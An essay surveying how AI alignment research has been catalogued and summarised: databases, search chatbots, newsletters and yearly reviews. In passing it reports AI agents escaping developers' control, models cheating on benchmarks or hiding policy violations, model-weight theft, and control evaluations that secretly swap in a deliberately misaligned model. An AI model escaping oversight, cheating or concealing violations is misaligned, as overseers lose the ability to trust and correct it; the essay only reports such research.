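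One commenter worried that the researchers had grouped the papers using the two-dimensional plot, which loses much of the information. The researchers replied that they had used all 768 numbers to form the groups and had drawn the plot afterwards. Another commenter asked whether papers added later would have changed the groups. When the researchers redrew the plot with the new papers, the original groups still occupied separate regions, but they had not rerun k-means on the larger collection and accepted that the groups might look slightly different if they did.

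### Forum posts against arXiv papers

In the first version of the data, the number of Alignment Forum posts grew rapidly from 2012 to 2022, while the number of arXiv papers fell in the last few of those years. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the fall was not real. Much of their arXiv list came from bibliographies not updated since 2020, so it had few later papers. Riedel and Deibel had considered a similar delay as a possible cause of their own missing papers.

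To find more alignment papers for their dataset, Kirchner and colleagues trained a program to recognise alignment research. They used alignment papers and other papers that those had cited as examples, holding back 20% for testing. The program combined the 768 numbers representing each article into a score between 0 and 1. They checked that it could also tell alignment papers from articles on quantum physics. Then they scored everything in arXiv's section on artificial intelligence and added the papers that scored above 0.75, a cutoff they had chosen after seeing how Alignment Forum posts scored and skimming the results. With the new papers included, the number of arXiv publications also rose quickly.

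The explanation of the decline is convincing. The size of the increase is harder to trust, because a score of 75% doesn't mean that a paper has a 75% chance of being about alignment. If the program was trained on equal numbers of the two kinds of example, a score of 75% is three times as common among alignment papers as among the others. But if only one paper in fifty in the whole section is about alignment, that score raises the odds from 1:49 to 3:49, a probability of about 6%. Papers well above the cutoff are much more likely to be about alignment, and ordinary AI papers may be easier to reject than papers that alignment researchers chose to cite. Still, some of the additions were presumably mistakes, and if the error rate was steady, their number would have grown along with the section, so part of the growth in "alignment research" on arXiv could be the growth of AI research.

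The forum and arXiv differed in subject as well as in pace. Most foundations research appeared on the Alignment Forum, and a few people wrote a large part of it. It included most of the field's seminal work but lay far from the applied groups, and the paper called it "insular". Adding more arXiv papers filled some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment, which weakens that judgement somewhat because part of the distance came from missing papers. The paper also notes that forum posts and academic papers differ in format, which affects the 768 numbers representing each text, so a post may land away from a paper on the same problem.

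*Unintentional AI safety research*, a later LessWrong post, cites a 2022 survey led by Thibodeau, one of the co-authors, in which about half of respondents called the Alignment Forum their main place to share research.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses the five groups to describe approaches to alignment, with its own representative works for each. It cites the same work on adversarial training, which teaches a system to withstand hostile inputs, under both agent and tool alignment. This overlap fits a continuum better than five separate subfields. One reader of the forum post wanted a version of the data to read offline on a phone after a global catastrophe, suggested burying phones with it installed, and offered to pay for the work.

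### From dataset to chatbot

In September 2022, a group of software engineers began working on the dataset. They had worked on Stampy, a volunteer project that answers newcomers' questions about AI safety. They wanted to make the dataset searchable for researchers, according to *AI Alignment Literature* (2022), a blog post by one of them. Over the next year they became the dataset's maintainers.

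In early 2023, StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* took up 1.2 gigabytes and included all of LessWrong, whatever the subject. Volunteers then cut it down to improve its quality, and a later version has 14,271 entries and takes up about 0.47 gigabytes. The dataset's file list shows 117 megabytes of arXiv papers and about 165 megabytes of posts from the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the EA Forum. The rest includes blogs, video transcripts and 3.7 megabytes of Arbital pages. On the dataset's introductory page, the volunteers warn that the LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk, and that anyone training a language model on them should be careful.

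The dataset's first public use came through a bounty. In early 2023 a LessWrong user, ArthurB, offered $5,000 for a chatbot that could take newcomers through the common bad arguments about alignment. *Alignment Chatbot* (2023), a set of slides from that April, lists three that people had built, including Stampy's. The maker of Stampy's chatbot had only a couple of days to work on it and, according to *Chatbot with Your Data* (2023), relied largely on parts from earlier projects.

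Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee, three students at McGill University, built another search tool, which they describe in *Introducing AlignmentSearch*. They split the dataset into blocks of about 220 tokens (words or parts of words), added the author and title to each block, and used an OpenAI model to turn each block into a list of numbers, as Kirchner and colleagues had done with titles and abstracts. This cost them about $50. When a user asked a question, the program turned it into numbers in the same way, found the closest blocks, and sent them to ChatGPT with the question and instructions to cite them. For follow-up questions it also sent the user's last four questions and ChatGPT's latest answer, but the blocks left little room for more.

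The students judged the answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4 and Bing, which were stronger systems. This was their impression, and they did not test it with a fixed set of questions. They answered the question "Isn't this just Bing but worse?" by describing their tool as a very specialised Bing that had a slightly weaker language model but was better at finding relevant paragraphs.

A commenter found that the students' program had trouble with basic questions. Asked why people think AI is an existential risk, it mentioned paper clips without explaining how an AI would come to make them, then turned to people who dismiss the risk and to the need for more research. Such failures are to be expected because the program retrieves the blocks of text that most resemble the question, and a paragraph that lists opinions about AI risk can resemble it more than one that explains the danger.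 The students removed LessWrong posts with negative karma and planned to favour Stampy's human-written answers, which should help. But most of a post's karma comes from its first days. If a popular post and its refutation both match a question, the program has no record of which held up, because the dataset doesn't include the results of the annual review.

AlignmentSearch also stopped working when somebody cancelled its key to OpenAI's models, and its makers sent users to the chatbot at AISafety.info, Stampy's website. In December 2023, markov (2023) announced the Stampy team's own prototype, built on AlignmentSearch, in *AI Safety Chatbot*. It added hand-written definitions of jargon, a choice of three difficulty levels, and links to human-written answers in a darker colour, so that users could tell them from the generated text. The team also planned to add new articles to the dataset automatically.

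| | What it includes | How it grows | Who maintains it | Last known update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel's database | Research motivated by TAI safety, about 930 works | Two people add and sort works by hand | Riedel and Deibel | Data from December 2020, licence added May 2021 |
| *AI Safety Papers* | The same works, with newsletter summaries | Copies the database | Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | August 2021 |
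| AI Alignment Research Dataset | Texts from chosen sites and lists, 14,271 entries | A program collects them | StampyAI's volunteers | About November 2023 |
| AISafety.info's chatbot | The dataset, plus sources that users suggest | Automatic, according to its makers | AISafety.info's volunteers | Announced December 2023 |

The date for the dataset comes from an August 2024 copy of its file list, in which the newest files were nine months old. The chatbot may have had newer texts, since it kept its own store of articles and the public files may have been exported only occasionally. An EA Forum user who was considering building something similar asked whether there were any updates or whether other tools had overtaken it.

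### Reference works written by language models

By 2026, one person could use a language model to sort the literature, as Corm did in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026). Corm, a former quantitative trader who had come to AI safety about a month earlier, could not find a good way to search for papers by technique or by the datasets they used. Corm asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for as many AI safety papers and existing lists as it could find, which produced about 350 papers. Corm then collected every paper that cited at least three of them, about 8,000 in all. Claude read, summarised and tagged the 3,000 or so that it confidently classed as AI safety, and the database now has close to 4,000 papers.

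This took a month, alongside another project. Riedel and Deibel had sorted about a fifth as many candidates and had called accurate classification difficult. Corm's database also has gaps. The three-citation requirement favours papers close to the first 350 and excludes those too early or too unusual to cite them. Corm is certain that some papers are missing, especially from 2020 and 2021. Blog posts are underrepresented because they have no arXiv entry, so much of the forum's own writing is missing. Corm also had Claude score each paper for novelty and usefulness, but advises readers not to rely much on the scores. Corm thinks most of the papers are not substantive and that academics write them to build careers. Riedel and Deibel's rule considered why a paper was written, but Claude's classification doesn't, so Corm's database probably includes many papers that theirs left out.

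The Longterm Wiki had language models write its articles. Its page on LessWrong has 1,919 words, 21 sections and 73 external links. The data stored with the page include a quality score of 44 and separate ratings for novelty (2.5), rigour (5), completeness (6.5) and usefulness for action (1). Software counted features such as tables, links and bullet points and combined them into a "structural score" of 11 out of 15. There is also a "suggested" score of 73. Since 11 out of 15 is 73%, the suggested score may just be the structural score as a percentage. If so, adding a diagram to a page could raise its suggested score.

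None of these numbers measures the page's accuracy, and the page contains at least three mistakes. It credits Yudkowsky's Sequences with influencing the formation of MIRI, but he helped found MIRI, under another name, in 2000, six years before he began to write them. It attributes the small number of responses to the 2020 community survey partly to the site's "transition period", although it dates the rebuilding of the site to 2017. It also claims that LessWrong had no direct involvement in FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, but a few paragraphs earlier it lists $2 million for the site's parent organisation from the Future Fund, FTX's charitable fund.

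These mistakes are hard to catch by checking links, because every paragraph has citations and the errors come from combining facts that are mostly right. Someone who knew the history would notice them at once, and a program that compared the page's statements with each other might find the last two. More than twenty of the links go to Wikipedia, so for much of the page a reader could just as well start there.

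The wiki also rated its sources. Its entry for technicalities, Stag and colleagues (2024), *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, gives the survey three out of five for credibility, a rating "inherited" from LessWrong, where it was published. A post that won the annual review would get the same rating as one its author had retracted. The annual review has produced better information than this over seven winters, and a program could easily have read it from the results pages.

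The wiki's page on LessWrong was last edited on 31 January 2026 and had an update interval of 45, presumably days, so the next check was due in mid-March. According to a notice on the wiki, nobody has actively maintained the wiki since May 2026. Language models had removed the shortage of writers that stopped Arbital, but somebody still had to pay for the updates and review the results.

### What a database adds when a language model can search

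Researchers may now have little need for a standing collection of the literature. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents try to fix known faults in other AI systems. Before they begin, four "librarian" agents survey earlier methods and write a shared summary for five researcher agents to read. The survey is as recent as its search, covers only the problem at hand, and needs no maintenance. But because all five researchers depend on it, a method the librarians miss is likely to be missing from all five lines of work.

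*RAP* (2026), a benchmark for predicting research attention, uses a much larger collection of 356,357 arXiv papers, with no forum posts. A language model extracted each paper's field, problem and direction from its title and abstract. A second model tidied the field names, and only fields with at least 50 papers counted. Software then grouped similar papers within each field, and the second model merged the groups into at most 15 research directions, each with written criteria for inclusion. Kirchner and colleagues had named their five groups by skimming. Written criteria let someone else check an assignment, though nobody could check more than a sample of so many papers.

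People still sort papers by hand when the category is subtle. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a study of work that connects alignment with society, started with 34,135 abstracts from a large archive of papers on language technology. The researchers narrowed these down with software, then paid three research assistants to label the remaining papers by whether they were about alignment, whether they had a social aspect, and what they tried to align a system to, among other things. They ended up with 281 papers. A general search engine could have found most of these one at a time, but the researchers would not have known when they had found them all.

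That is the best argument for a database. A search gives a reader some relevant papers, while a database with a stated rule lets them count, compare years, or conclude that nobody has worked on a problem. Such conclusions depend on how much the database misses, and there is a standard way to estimate this from two lists. If one has *n*₁ papers, the other *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, then the whole literature has about

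*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

papers. With lists of 400 and 500 that share 250, the estimate is 800. But this assumes that the lists are independent. If whoever made the longer list began by copying the shorter one, all 400 overlap, and the estimate drops to 500, as though nothing were missing. The alignment databases have this problem. Riedel and Deibel drew on earlier reviews and the Alignment Newsletter's spreadsheet, Kirchner and colleagues started from Riedel and Deibel, and Corm's first step was to collect existing lists. A paper that the early lists overlooked could stay out of all of them, and their agreement would look like evidence that the search was complete.

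General search also remains weak for both forum posts and academic research. Google Scholar doesn't count citations to forum posts, so one of the makers of the 2020 database wanted to use votes and comments instead. The database's 358 web items, chosen more or less at random, included 106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the EA Forum. technicalities and colleagues searched conferences and arXiv for work that never reaches the forums, and still warned that academic research was hard to discover. Search tools don't settle whether a blog post and a journal article should count equally, so anyone compiling a collection of both has to decide.

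## Newsletters and digests after the Alignment Newsletter

Since Rohin Shah stopped sending out the Alignment Newsletter in July 2022, organisations, journalists, researchers at AI companies and a language model have taken on parts of his job, but nobody has taken over all of it. By March 2025 there were enough newsletters for Bryce Robertson to announce a directory of them on AISafety.com, which the EA Forum's *AI safety resources and materials* lists.

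### The Center for AI Safety's two newsletters

The closest replacement for the Alignment Newsletter was the ML Safety Newsletter, which already existed when Shah's ended. Dan Hendrycks, who had written summaries for Shah, started it in about 2021. He now directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that publishes it. According to *MLSN #8*, the newsletter covers empirical safety research in a form meant to be "palatable" to machine learning researchers in general. Shah had also hoped to reach them, but he wrote mainly for researchers already working on alignment.

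In the spring of 2023 the Center for AI Safety started the AI Safety Newsletter for readers with no technical background, announcing it in *MLSN #9*. The Center still recommends the older ML Safety Newsletter "for highly technical safety news".

The two newsletters have since come out at very different rates. Dan H's list of posts on the EA Forum shows that the technical newsletter reached issue 10 on 13 September 2023 and the general one reached issue 22 six days later. Nine more technical issues came out over the next thirty months, or three or four a year. The general newsletter, which began as a weekly and later became fortnightly, has averaged about twenty a year. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* archive shows that it was still on schedule at issue 86, on 24 November 2026. The Center doesn't seem to have explained the difference. A technical issue probably takes longer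 because somebody has to understand several new papers, while the general newsletter can draw partly on press reports.

Laura Hiscott and Hendrycks write the general newsletter, which mostly covers events. None of the twelve headlines from June to November 2026 is about a research paper, though three of the subtitles mention a benchmark or a technical report. The headlines' subjects include the US midterm elections, a White House accord with six AI companies, and attacks by AI agents that escaped their developers' control. A typical issue, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*, covers diplomacy between the US and China, a failed plan for Anthropic and OpenAI to test each other's models, and a benchmark that measures how often AI models cheat.

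According to the sign-up page, the newsletter has over 23,000 subscribers, about nine times as many as Shah's had at the end. Its publisher, the Center for AI Safety, has its own views on AI policy, and *AISN #45* (2024) lists advocacy as one of the center's three areas of work, alongside research and field-building.

### Paper digests from inside the AI companies

Johannes Gasteiger chooses the month's best papers for *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a free blog and email that he started in about 2024. Gasteiger (2025) says that he works on alignment science at Anthropic and that his opinions are his own. The blog's tagline, quoted in Reletter's *AI Safety at the Frontier* entry, includes the words "Obviously, subjective".

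Each issue names one or two papers of the month, then gives the main findings of several others. The January 2026 issue, *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), begins with activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They can catch users trying to get around the model's safeguards about as reliably as a second language model would, with a tiny fraction of the computation. In another paper, adding invented documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training reduced its misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%.

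Gasteiger deliberately leaves out forum posts. In *Paper Highlights November 24*, he recommends his selection to people who mainly follow LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and might miss research published elsewhere.

Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, sends out a list of new arXiv papers roughly once a week. He calls it *AI Safety Papers*, which is also the name of Ozzie Gooen's 2021 website. The newsletter had reached 62 issues by the spring of 2026, and Dotiwalla keeps the full list of papers separately.

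Both men could select research from the companies they work for. Gasteiger's January issue opened with a method that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both put into use. It may well have been the most important result that month, but a reader can't tell whether an outsider would have ranked it first.

It isn't clear whether Gasteiger still publishes. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists the January 2026 issue as the latest and gives its age as four months. But Reletter's entry for the *ML Safety Newsletter* stops at issue 18, although issue 19 came out on 12 March 2026, so the directory is weak evidence that Gasteiger has stopped.

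### Journalists and policy writers

Shakeel Hashim writes and edits Transformer, a newsletter on AI and AI policy. Filan (2025) interviewed him about it in *38.4*, an episode of Filan's podcast on alignment research. At the time, Hashim was grants director and journalist in residence at Tarbell, a nonprofit that supports reporting on AI.

Like Shah, Hashim began with the problem that too much happens every week for anyone to keep track of. He thought that newsletters from media organisations mostly covered those organisations' own stories, and that others kept to one area, such as fundraising or policy. His weekly digest is meant to cover everything quickly. Most items get about a sentence, with a link for readers who want more, so Shah would have called nearly all of it advertisement rather than explanation.

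He also writes longer pieces that spell out arguments insiders make mostly in conversation. One was about compute thresholds, rules that apply only to AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. He thought many people had good reasons for supporting these rules but few had explained those reasons briefly and well. In their essay on research debt, Olah and Carter complained that scientists who explain other people's ideas have no career path. Journalists have one, but Hashim says the main reason there isn't more good reporting on AI is that news organisations are short of money.

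Hashim's readers include people in AI, journalists and policymakers. He especially wants journalists to take AI researchers' expectations more seriously. He says many journalists treat predictions of human-level AI as marketing, although the researchers sincerely believe them. He accepts that journalists have reason to be sceptical, but would like them to ask what would happen to the economy or politics if the predictions came true. He told Filan that he spends less time on technical work, so a researcher would not learn much from *Transformer* about new alignment methods. The newsletter was running in spring 2026, according to its Reletter entry, which lists a recent article on the software company Palantir.

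Jack Clark's Import AI is older than the Alignment Newsletter. Alignment Research Feed, a website that collects new writing on AI safety, lists issue 454 under 20 April 2026, and 454 weekly issues take almost nine years. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls it a newsletter about AI research, and safety is only one of its subjects. Issue 454 covered attempts to automate alignment research, a safety study of a Chinese model, and a number format that makes computer chips more efficient.

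Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent writer, collects the week's AI news in long numbered posts on his blog and on LessWrong. In early 2024 the Alignment Forum's page on newsletters listed post number 53 alongside issues of the AI Safety Newsletter. Like Shah, he gives his own opinions throughout, but he covers AI news in general rather than mainly research papers.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, has published a newsletter since 2023 on work in China to reduce the risks from AI, especially extreme ones. Most English-speaking researchers can't follow this work for themselves. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* states that no government or political group funds the organisation. The newsletter had over 1,000 subscribers by April 2025. The Alignment Newsletter had a Mandarin translation, and Concordia AI's newsletter now brings Chinese debates to readers abroad.

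That month's issue was late. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) attributes the delay to the staff's work on the AI Action Summit in France and on other research, and announces a return to monthly publication. Only eight more numbered issues appeared in the next seventeen months. Concordia AI then published four, by Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad, in the seven weeks from 10 September to 29 October 2026, as China and the US prepared for and then held talks on AI. Unnumbered articles filled some of the earlier gaps. The staff evidently fit the newsletter around their other work, as Shah did.

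Other organisations publish newsletters that include news about themselves. The Future of Life Institute claims more than 40,000 subscribers for its monthly newsletter, and lists its own activities first in the newsletter's description, before policy and research. MIRI's March 2026 newsletter mostly promoted a documentary film. An earlier digest from Apart, which runs research hackathons, combined summaries of new safety papers with notices of courses, jobs and its own events.

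### A language model as editor

In February 2026, Craig Dickson introduced a website called *The Guardrail* on the EA Forum. Every day a program collects new papers from arXiv, and Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash picks out and tags those about AI safety. Once a week it ranks the ten best by significance and novelty, and subscribers get the list by email. Dickson built it because he was tired of scanning hundreds of abstracts to keep up.

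According to The Guardrail's archive, its program reviewed 9,716 papers in the eleven weeks from 12 January to 29 March 2026, or about 880 a week, and picked 110. Shah needed about five minutes to decide whether a paper belonged in his newsletter, so the first sorting alone would have taken him more than seventy hours a week. But most of these papers can't be about safety in any strict sense, because the program reviews more papers in five average weeks than Corm's database of safety research holds for all the years since 2020.

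The model's selections are harder to defend. One weekly top ten in The Guardrail includes a paper on detecting AI-written text, which its one-sentence summary describes as meeting "a critical challenge in AI safety". Riedel and Deibel would probably have left it out of their bibliography, because people would want to detect such text even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Another summary in the same issue calls its paper's subject a key aspect of safe and reliable AI. Such descriptions don't help readers decide which papers to open if every paper gets one.

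Dickson admits that the program misses relevant papers and lets in irrelevant ones. He asked EA Forum users whether the site duplicated something that already existed. He wrote that he was committed to maintaining the site because of a small grant from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, but he didn't say for how long. The last weekly issue in the archive is from 30 March 2026.

Readers can also set up such a digest for themselves. In *Using Octonous as an AI Safety Engineer*, an engineer at Mozilla.ai describes getting a summary of the week's safety research, with citations, every Friday from one of the company's products, and says this has saved hours. The piece advertises the product, but published accounts of how people in the field keep up are rare. Nobody seems to have repeated Filan's 2022 survey, so there is little evidence about which of the newer digests researchers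 read.

| Newsletter | Written by | Began | Frequency | Stated subscribers | Last known issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Newsletter | Hiscott and Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 2023 | Fortnightly | Over 23,000 | 24 November 2026 |
| ML Safety Newsletter | Alice Blair and Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | About 2021 | Three or four a year | – | 12 March 2026 |
| AI Safety at the Frontier | Gasteiger | About 2024 | Monthly | – | Papers of January 2026 |
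| AI Safety Papers | Dotiwalla | – | Roughly weekly | – | Spring 2026 |
| Transformer | Hashim and others | By 2024 | Weekly digest and articles | – | Spring 2026 |
| Import AI | Clark | By 2017 | Weekly | – | 20 April 2026 |
| AI Safety in China | Wagner and Lindblad, Concordia AI | 2023 | Irregular | Over 1,000 (2025) | 29 October 2026 |
| The Guardrail | A language model, run by Dickson | 2026 | Weekly | – | 30 March 2026 |

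### A recent issue beside one of Shah's

Issue 19 of the ML Safety Newsletter is comparable to issue 173 of the Alignment Newsletter, since both summarise a few papers at some length for technical readers. Issue 19 takes its title, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, from its first item, which explains the training method well. OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 on ordinary tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A quarter of the time, they also had it report after the task whether it had broken OpenAI's safety policy. A second language model judged the report, and GPT-5 earned its reward for an accurate report whether or not it had broken the policy, so hiding a violation would not increase its reward.

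The summary also explains why the researchers separated this reward from the rewards for doing tasks well. If developers punished a model for what it confessed, it could avoid punishment either by behaving well or by keeping quiet, and the training would encourage both. This is an explanation in Shah's sense, because a reader learns why the method works. But it's less exact than his account of Chinchilla, which gave the equations and the fitted exponents. The ML Safety Newsletter reports that GPT-5 became "much more likely" to confess, with the numbers only in a chart.

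The two newsletters differ most in how they present opinions. Shah gave his under his own name, after the summary. Each item in the ML Safety Newsletter ends with an unsigned section called "Why This Matters". Alignment Research Feed credits the issue to Alice Blair, but it isn't clear whether the judgements are hers, Hendrycks's or the Center's. The heading also encourages the writer to argue that the paper is important. The issue includes some caveats, such as a warning that confessions won't expose all deception by very advanced systems. None of its items suggests that a paper isn't very good, but Shah seldom did that either, and he kept his harsher remarks out of the public edition.

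The lack of a signature matters most for the issue's third paper, on stealing a language model's weights, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety wrote with colleagues at two universities. A thief who has to send the weights out slowly to avoid notice wants the file as small as possible, but heavy compression damages the model. The researchers found that the thief can repair most of the damage with further training. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, this takes about 1 billion tokens of text, compared with 7 trillion to train the model from scratch. According to the newsletter's comment, earlier analyses "significantly underestimate" how easily somebody could steal a model. That may be right, but the Center is judging its own paper. Shah had the same conflict of interest in his issue on DeepMind's papers, but his readers knew the opinions were his.

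The general newsletter goes further and mixes opinion with news. Issue 82 quotes Donald Trump on leaving AI alone, then immediately suggests that he may have been rebuking the heads of AI companies. Journalists often write like this, and the newsletter marks the suggestion as a guess, but a reader who wants only the facts has to separate them from the interpretation.

Neither of the Center's newsletters has a searchable record like Shah's spreadsheet of summaries and opinions. Their archives list issues by date, and issue 19 of the ML Safety Newsletter doesn't refer back to any earlier one. Dotiwalla's full list and The Guardrail's tagged papers are easier to search, but they don't include a researcher's opinion of each paper. Anyone who wants an informed reader's opinion of a paper from 2024 has to guess which newsletter covered it and then look through the issues from around that time.

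### A loss for researchers or a division of labour

Shah summarised the field for people who worked in it. The newsletters with the most subscribers now come from organisations that want to inform the public and influence policy. One reason is that there is now too much research for one person to read. Another is that AI safety has become a political subject, so many more people want to follow it, and most of them don't need the details of a training method. Organisations and funders also have reason to pay for newsletters that reach legislators and journalists.

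There is a fairly strong case that having several newsletters is a sensible division of labour. Few of the subscribers Shah looked up in 2019 belonged to the community worried about existential risk, and many of the others might have been better off with a general newsletter. A policymaker can now follow Transformer, and a machine learning researcher can read the ML Safety Newsletter without first learning the community's vocabulary. An information cascade is also less likely with several editors than with one who has a large readership, as long as they choose independently. Two of the digests covered activation oracles, a way of getting information out of a language model. A reader who sees a subject in both has slightly better evidence that it matters than one who saw it only in Shah's newsletter.

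Researchers also lost less than it seems. Before 2022, Shah had given up on providing an overview of the field, and few of the paid alignment researchers in Filan's survey had used his newsletter.

The more serious loss is in coverage of forum posts. Gasteiger excludes them, Dotiwalla and The Guardrail take their papers from arXiv, and the ML Safety Newsletter covers only empirical research. Much of the work on the foundations of alignment appears only as posts, and none of the newsletters above is meant to summarise it for researchers. Shah covered papers and posts together, though he included little on agent foundations. Promotion and karma still draw attention to some posts, but someone who has been away for six months can't catch up by reading a few digests. The yearly surveys of alignment research cover both papers and posts, but readers may wait up to a year for the next one.

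## Yearly surveys of alignment research, from Larks to the shallow reviews

Someone returning to alignment research after a long absence can read one yearly survey instead of fifty newsletters. There have been two long-running series. From 2016 to 2021, the forum user Larks reviewed each year's research for people deciding where to donate. Since 2023, the consultancy Arb Research has published "shallow reviews", which list who is working on what, and why.

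### Larks's guide for donors

Larks compared himself to GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and to an analyst who assesses shares for investors. He judged what each organisation had produced over the year and compared it with the organisation's budget, to get a rough idea of how much research it produced per dollar. He also compared reserves with budgets to see who needed money most urgently. An organisation with $100,000 in the bank and a yearly budget of $400,000, for example, would run out of money in three months without new donations. His last review covers the twelve months to 30 November 2021, a cutoff he probably chose so that donors could read the review before the end of the year.

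Research per dollar is an average, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar will buy. An organisation that spends $1 million a year and produces ten good papers averages one for every $100,000. If it already employs the best people it can find, another $100,000 may buy much less than one more paper. Comparing reserves with budgets identifies only the simplest case, in which an organisation has so much money that a donation would change nothing for years.

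Research also has no natural unit for measuring output. In an early review, Larks admitted that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and had weighed output against resources subjectively. He singled out the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute for producing so much on a budget roughly a tenth the size of others'. He saw MIRI's work as a long-shot bet on its own view of the strategic situation, but he valued the organization because hardly anyone could replace it, which a ratio of papers to dollars would not measure.

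Readers used the reviews for more than deciding where to donate. A commenter on *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (2016) welcomed the bibliography and recommended the post as an overview of papers from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* calls summarising a year's output heroic, but gives Larks more credit for drawing general conclusions about where the research was heading. In the comments on a later review, a co-founder of the nonprofit Ought explained how its research tool Elicit related to alignment. Another commenter disliked general arguments against funding groups in the San Francisco Bay Area, such as the area's high costs and the claim that people there reason badly. They suggested comparing organisations that work in the same research area, such as OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind in London.

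Larks doesn't seem to have explained why he stopped writing his reviews after 2021, and by 2023 Arb Research was referring to "the late Larks reviews". In 2022, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* named them among its predecessors. Its table gives each team's problem, approach and size. Team Shard, for example, had started that spring and had four to six people.

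### "Nearly no ratchet"

In the first shallow review, Gavin Leech of Arb Research complained that "the field has nearly no ratchet", meaning that little kept it from forgetting what it had learned. Researchers had no shared knowledge of what everyone was doing and why, or of which ideas people had abandoned or merely renamed. When Leech entered the field, people warned him that it had no settled framework. Five years later, the active research agendas had changed completely, and most overviews of the field were too old to be much use.

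Leech wrote his post mainly to help readers find out what had happened to an exciting idea they once heard about at a conference, or roughly how many people were working on a problem, rather than to guide donors. He called the post unreadably long and expected people to search it. He included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had worked on recently, but left out governance, secret work, and research by academics who didn't describe it as alignment. He warned that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims and encouraged readers to point them out.

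He signed off with "See you in 5 years", but the next edition came out a year later. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third edition.

### What an entry contains

The entries have kept much the same form since 2023. The 2025 entry on unlearning (methods for making an AI system forget something) is typical.

| Field | Entry on unlearning, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Summary | Remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model without retraining it from scratch |
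| Theory of change | If a model learns something dangerous, such as virology or hacking, developers can erase it afterwards, which is cheaper and faster than retraining |
| Approach | Engineering, and study of the model's internal workings |
| Target case | Pessimistic |
| Names | 16 researchers |
| Critiques | One paper, which calls existing tests of unlearning inconclusive |
| Funders | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the MacArthur Foundation, government institutes, AI companies |
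| Estimated staff | 10 to 50 full-time equivalents |
| Outputs | 18 papers and posts |

The *theory of change* is how the work is supposed to make AI safer. The *target case* is how hard an agenda assumes alignment to be, on a scale that Arb borrowed from Richard Ngo. In the optimistic case, for example, an AI system's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reaches its answers. In the worst case, systems seek power and deceive people from the start. The pessimistic case falls somewhere in between.

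Since 2024, entries have also named the alignment problems the work would help with if it succeeded. The problems come from a list by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, and the matching is Arb's best guess. Readers can look up agendas by problem on the website that Ozzie Gooen and his institute built for the 2025 edition. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values and six for the problem that a system pursuing a goal has reasons to resist being shut down.

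The lists of outputs are more reliable than the staff numbers, because the outputs are links that anyone can open and the staff numbers are guesses. The 2023 edition put about 1,000 people on *iterative alignment*, the everyday work of improving a model by correcting its outputs, and the 2025 edition put more than 500 on it "in some sense". The difference probably comes from how Arb counted, since AI companies are unlikely to have halved their teams during a boom. The lists of names can also mislead. The *Pragmatic interpretability* entry in the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, which covers attempts to solve practical safety problems by looking inside AI systems, names ten people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers, but lists only three outputs.

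The theory of change isn't always the researchers' own. For iterative alignment, Leech had to write one in 2023, noting that he had never seen the companies state it. It assumes, among other things, that dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment and that no AI system will turn deceptive without warning. The 2024 edition still marked it as "imputed". The 2025 edition has nearly the same text but puts it in quotation marks and drops the label, so a new reader could easily take it for the companies' stated view.

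Leech also included a field for Eliezer Yudkowsky's criteria for judging a safety project, such as whether it had trustworthy leaders. He deliberately put only a question mark there in nearly every entry, to remind researchers how little they knew about each other. The 2024 edition dropped the field as clutter.

### Where one agenda ends and another begins

The reviews sort work by research agenda. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" may hold an agenda together, rather than its methods or aims. Anthropic's research on circuits, the small mechanisms inside a neural network, is at one extreme, with a clear programme and recognisable leaders. Iterative alignment is at the other, with hundreds of people working on it who may not think of themselves as sharing an agenda.

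This makes it hard to count agendas. The 2025 edition has about 70, but the team split and merged many of them while writing, and another team could have ended up with 50 or 100. The 2024 edition also left out exploratory research that had no manifesto to attach it to.

The way the reviews sort research has also changed. In 2023 Leech placed each piece of work in one cluster. The 2024 team found that much of the best work had landed under "miscellaneous", and wondered whether its categories were wrong or the field didn't fit a tree structure. In 2025 a person or a paper could appear under several headings, and the main division was now between "black-box" work, which deals with a model's behaviour, and "white-box" work, which deals with its internals. The team tried grouping the papers with software, as Kirchner and colleagues had done in 2022, but thought the results were poor and went back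 to sorting by hand.

### Two agendas over three editions

AI control, which guards against AI systems that try to do harm, first appeared in the reviews as the project of one nonprofit, Redwood Research. The 2023 entry, "Redwood: control evaluations", describes how Redwood tests a plan for using an AI system. Researchers secretly replace the system with one they deliberately made misaligned, and simulate what follows. The test ends when a catastrophe happens, the people and software following the plan catch the replacement, or the scenario finishes safely. Leech guessed that about ten people worked on this, and he listed one long post, with another on the way.

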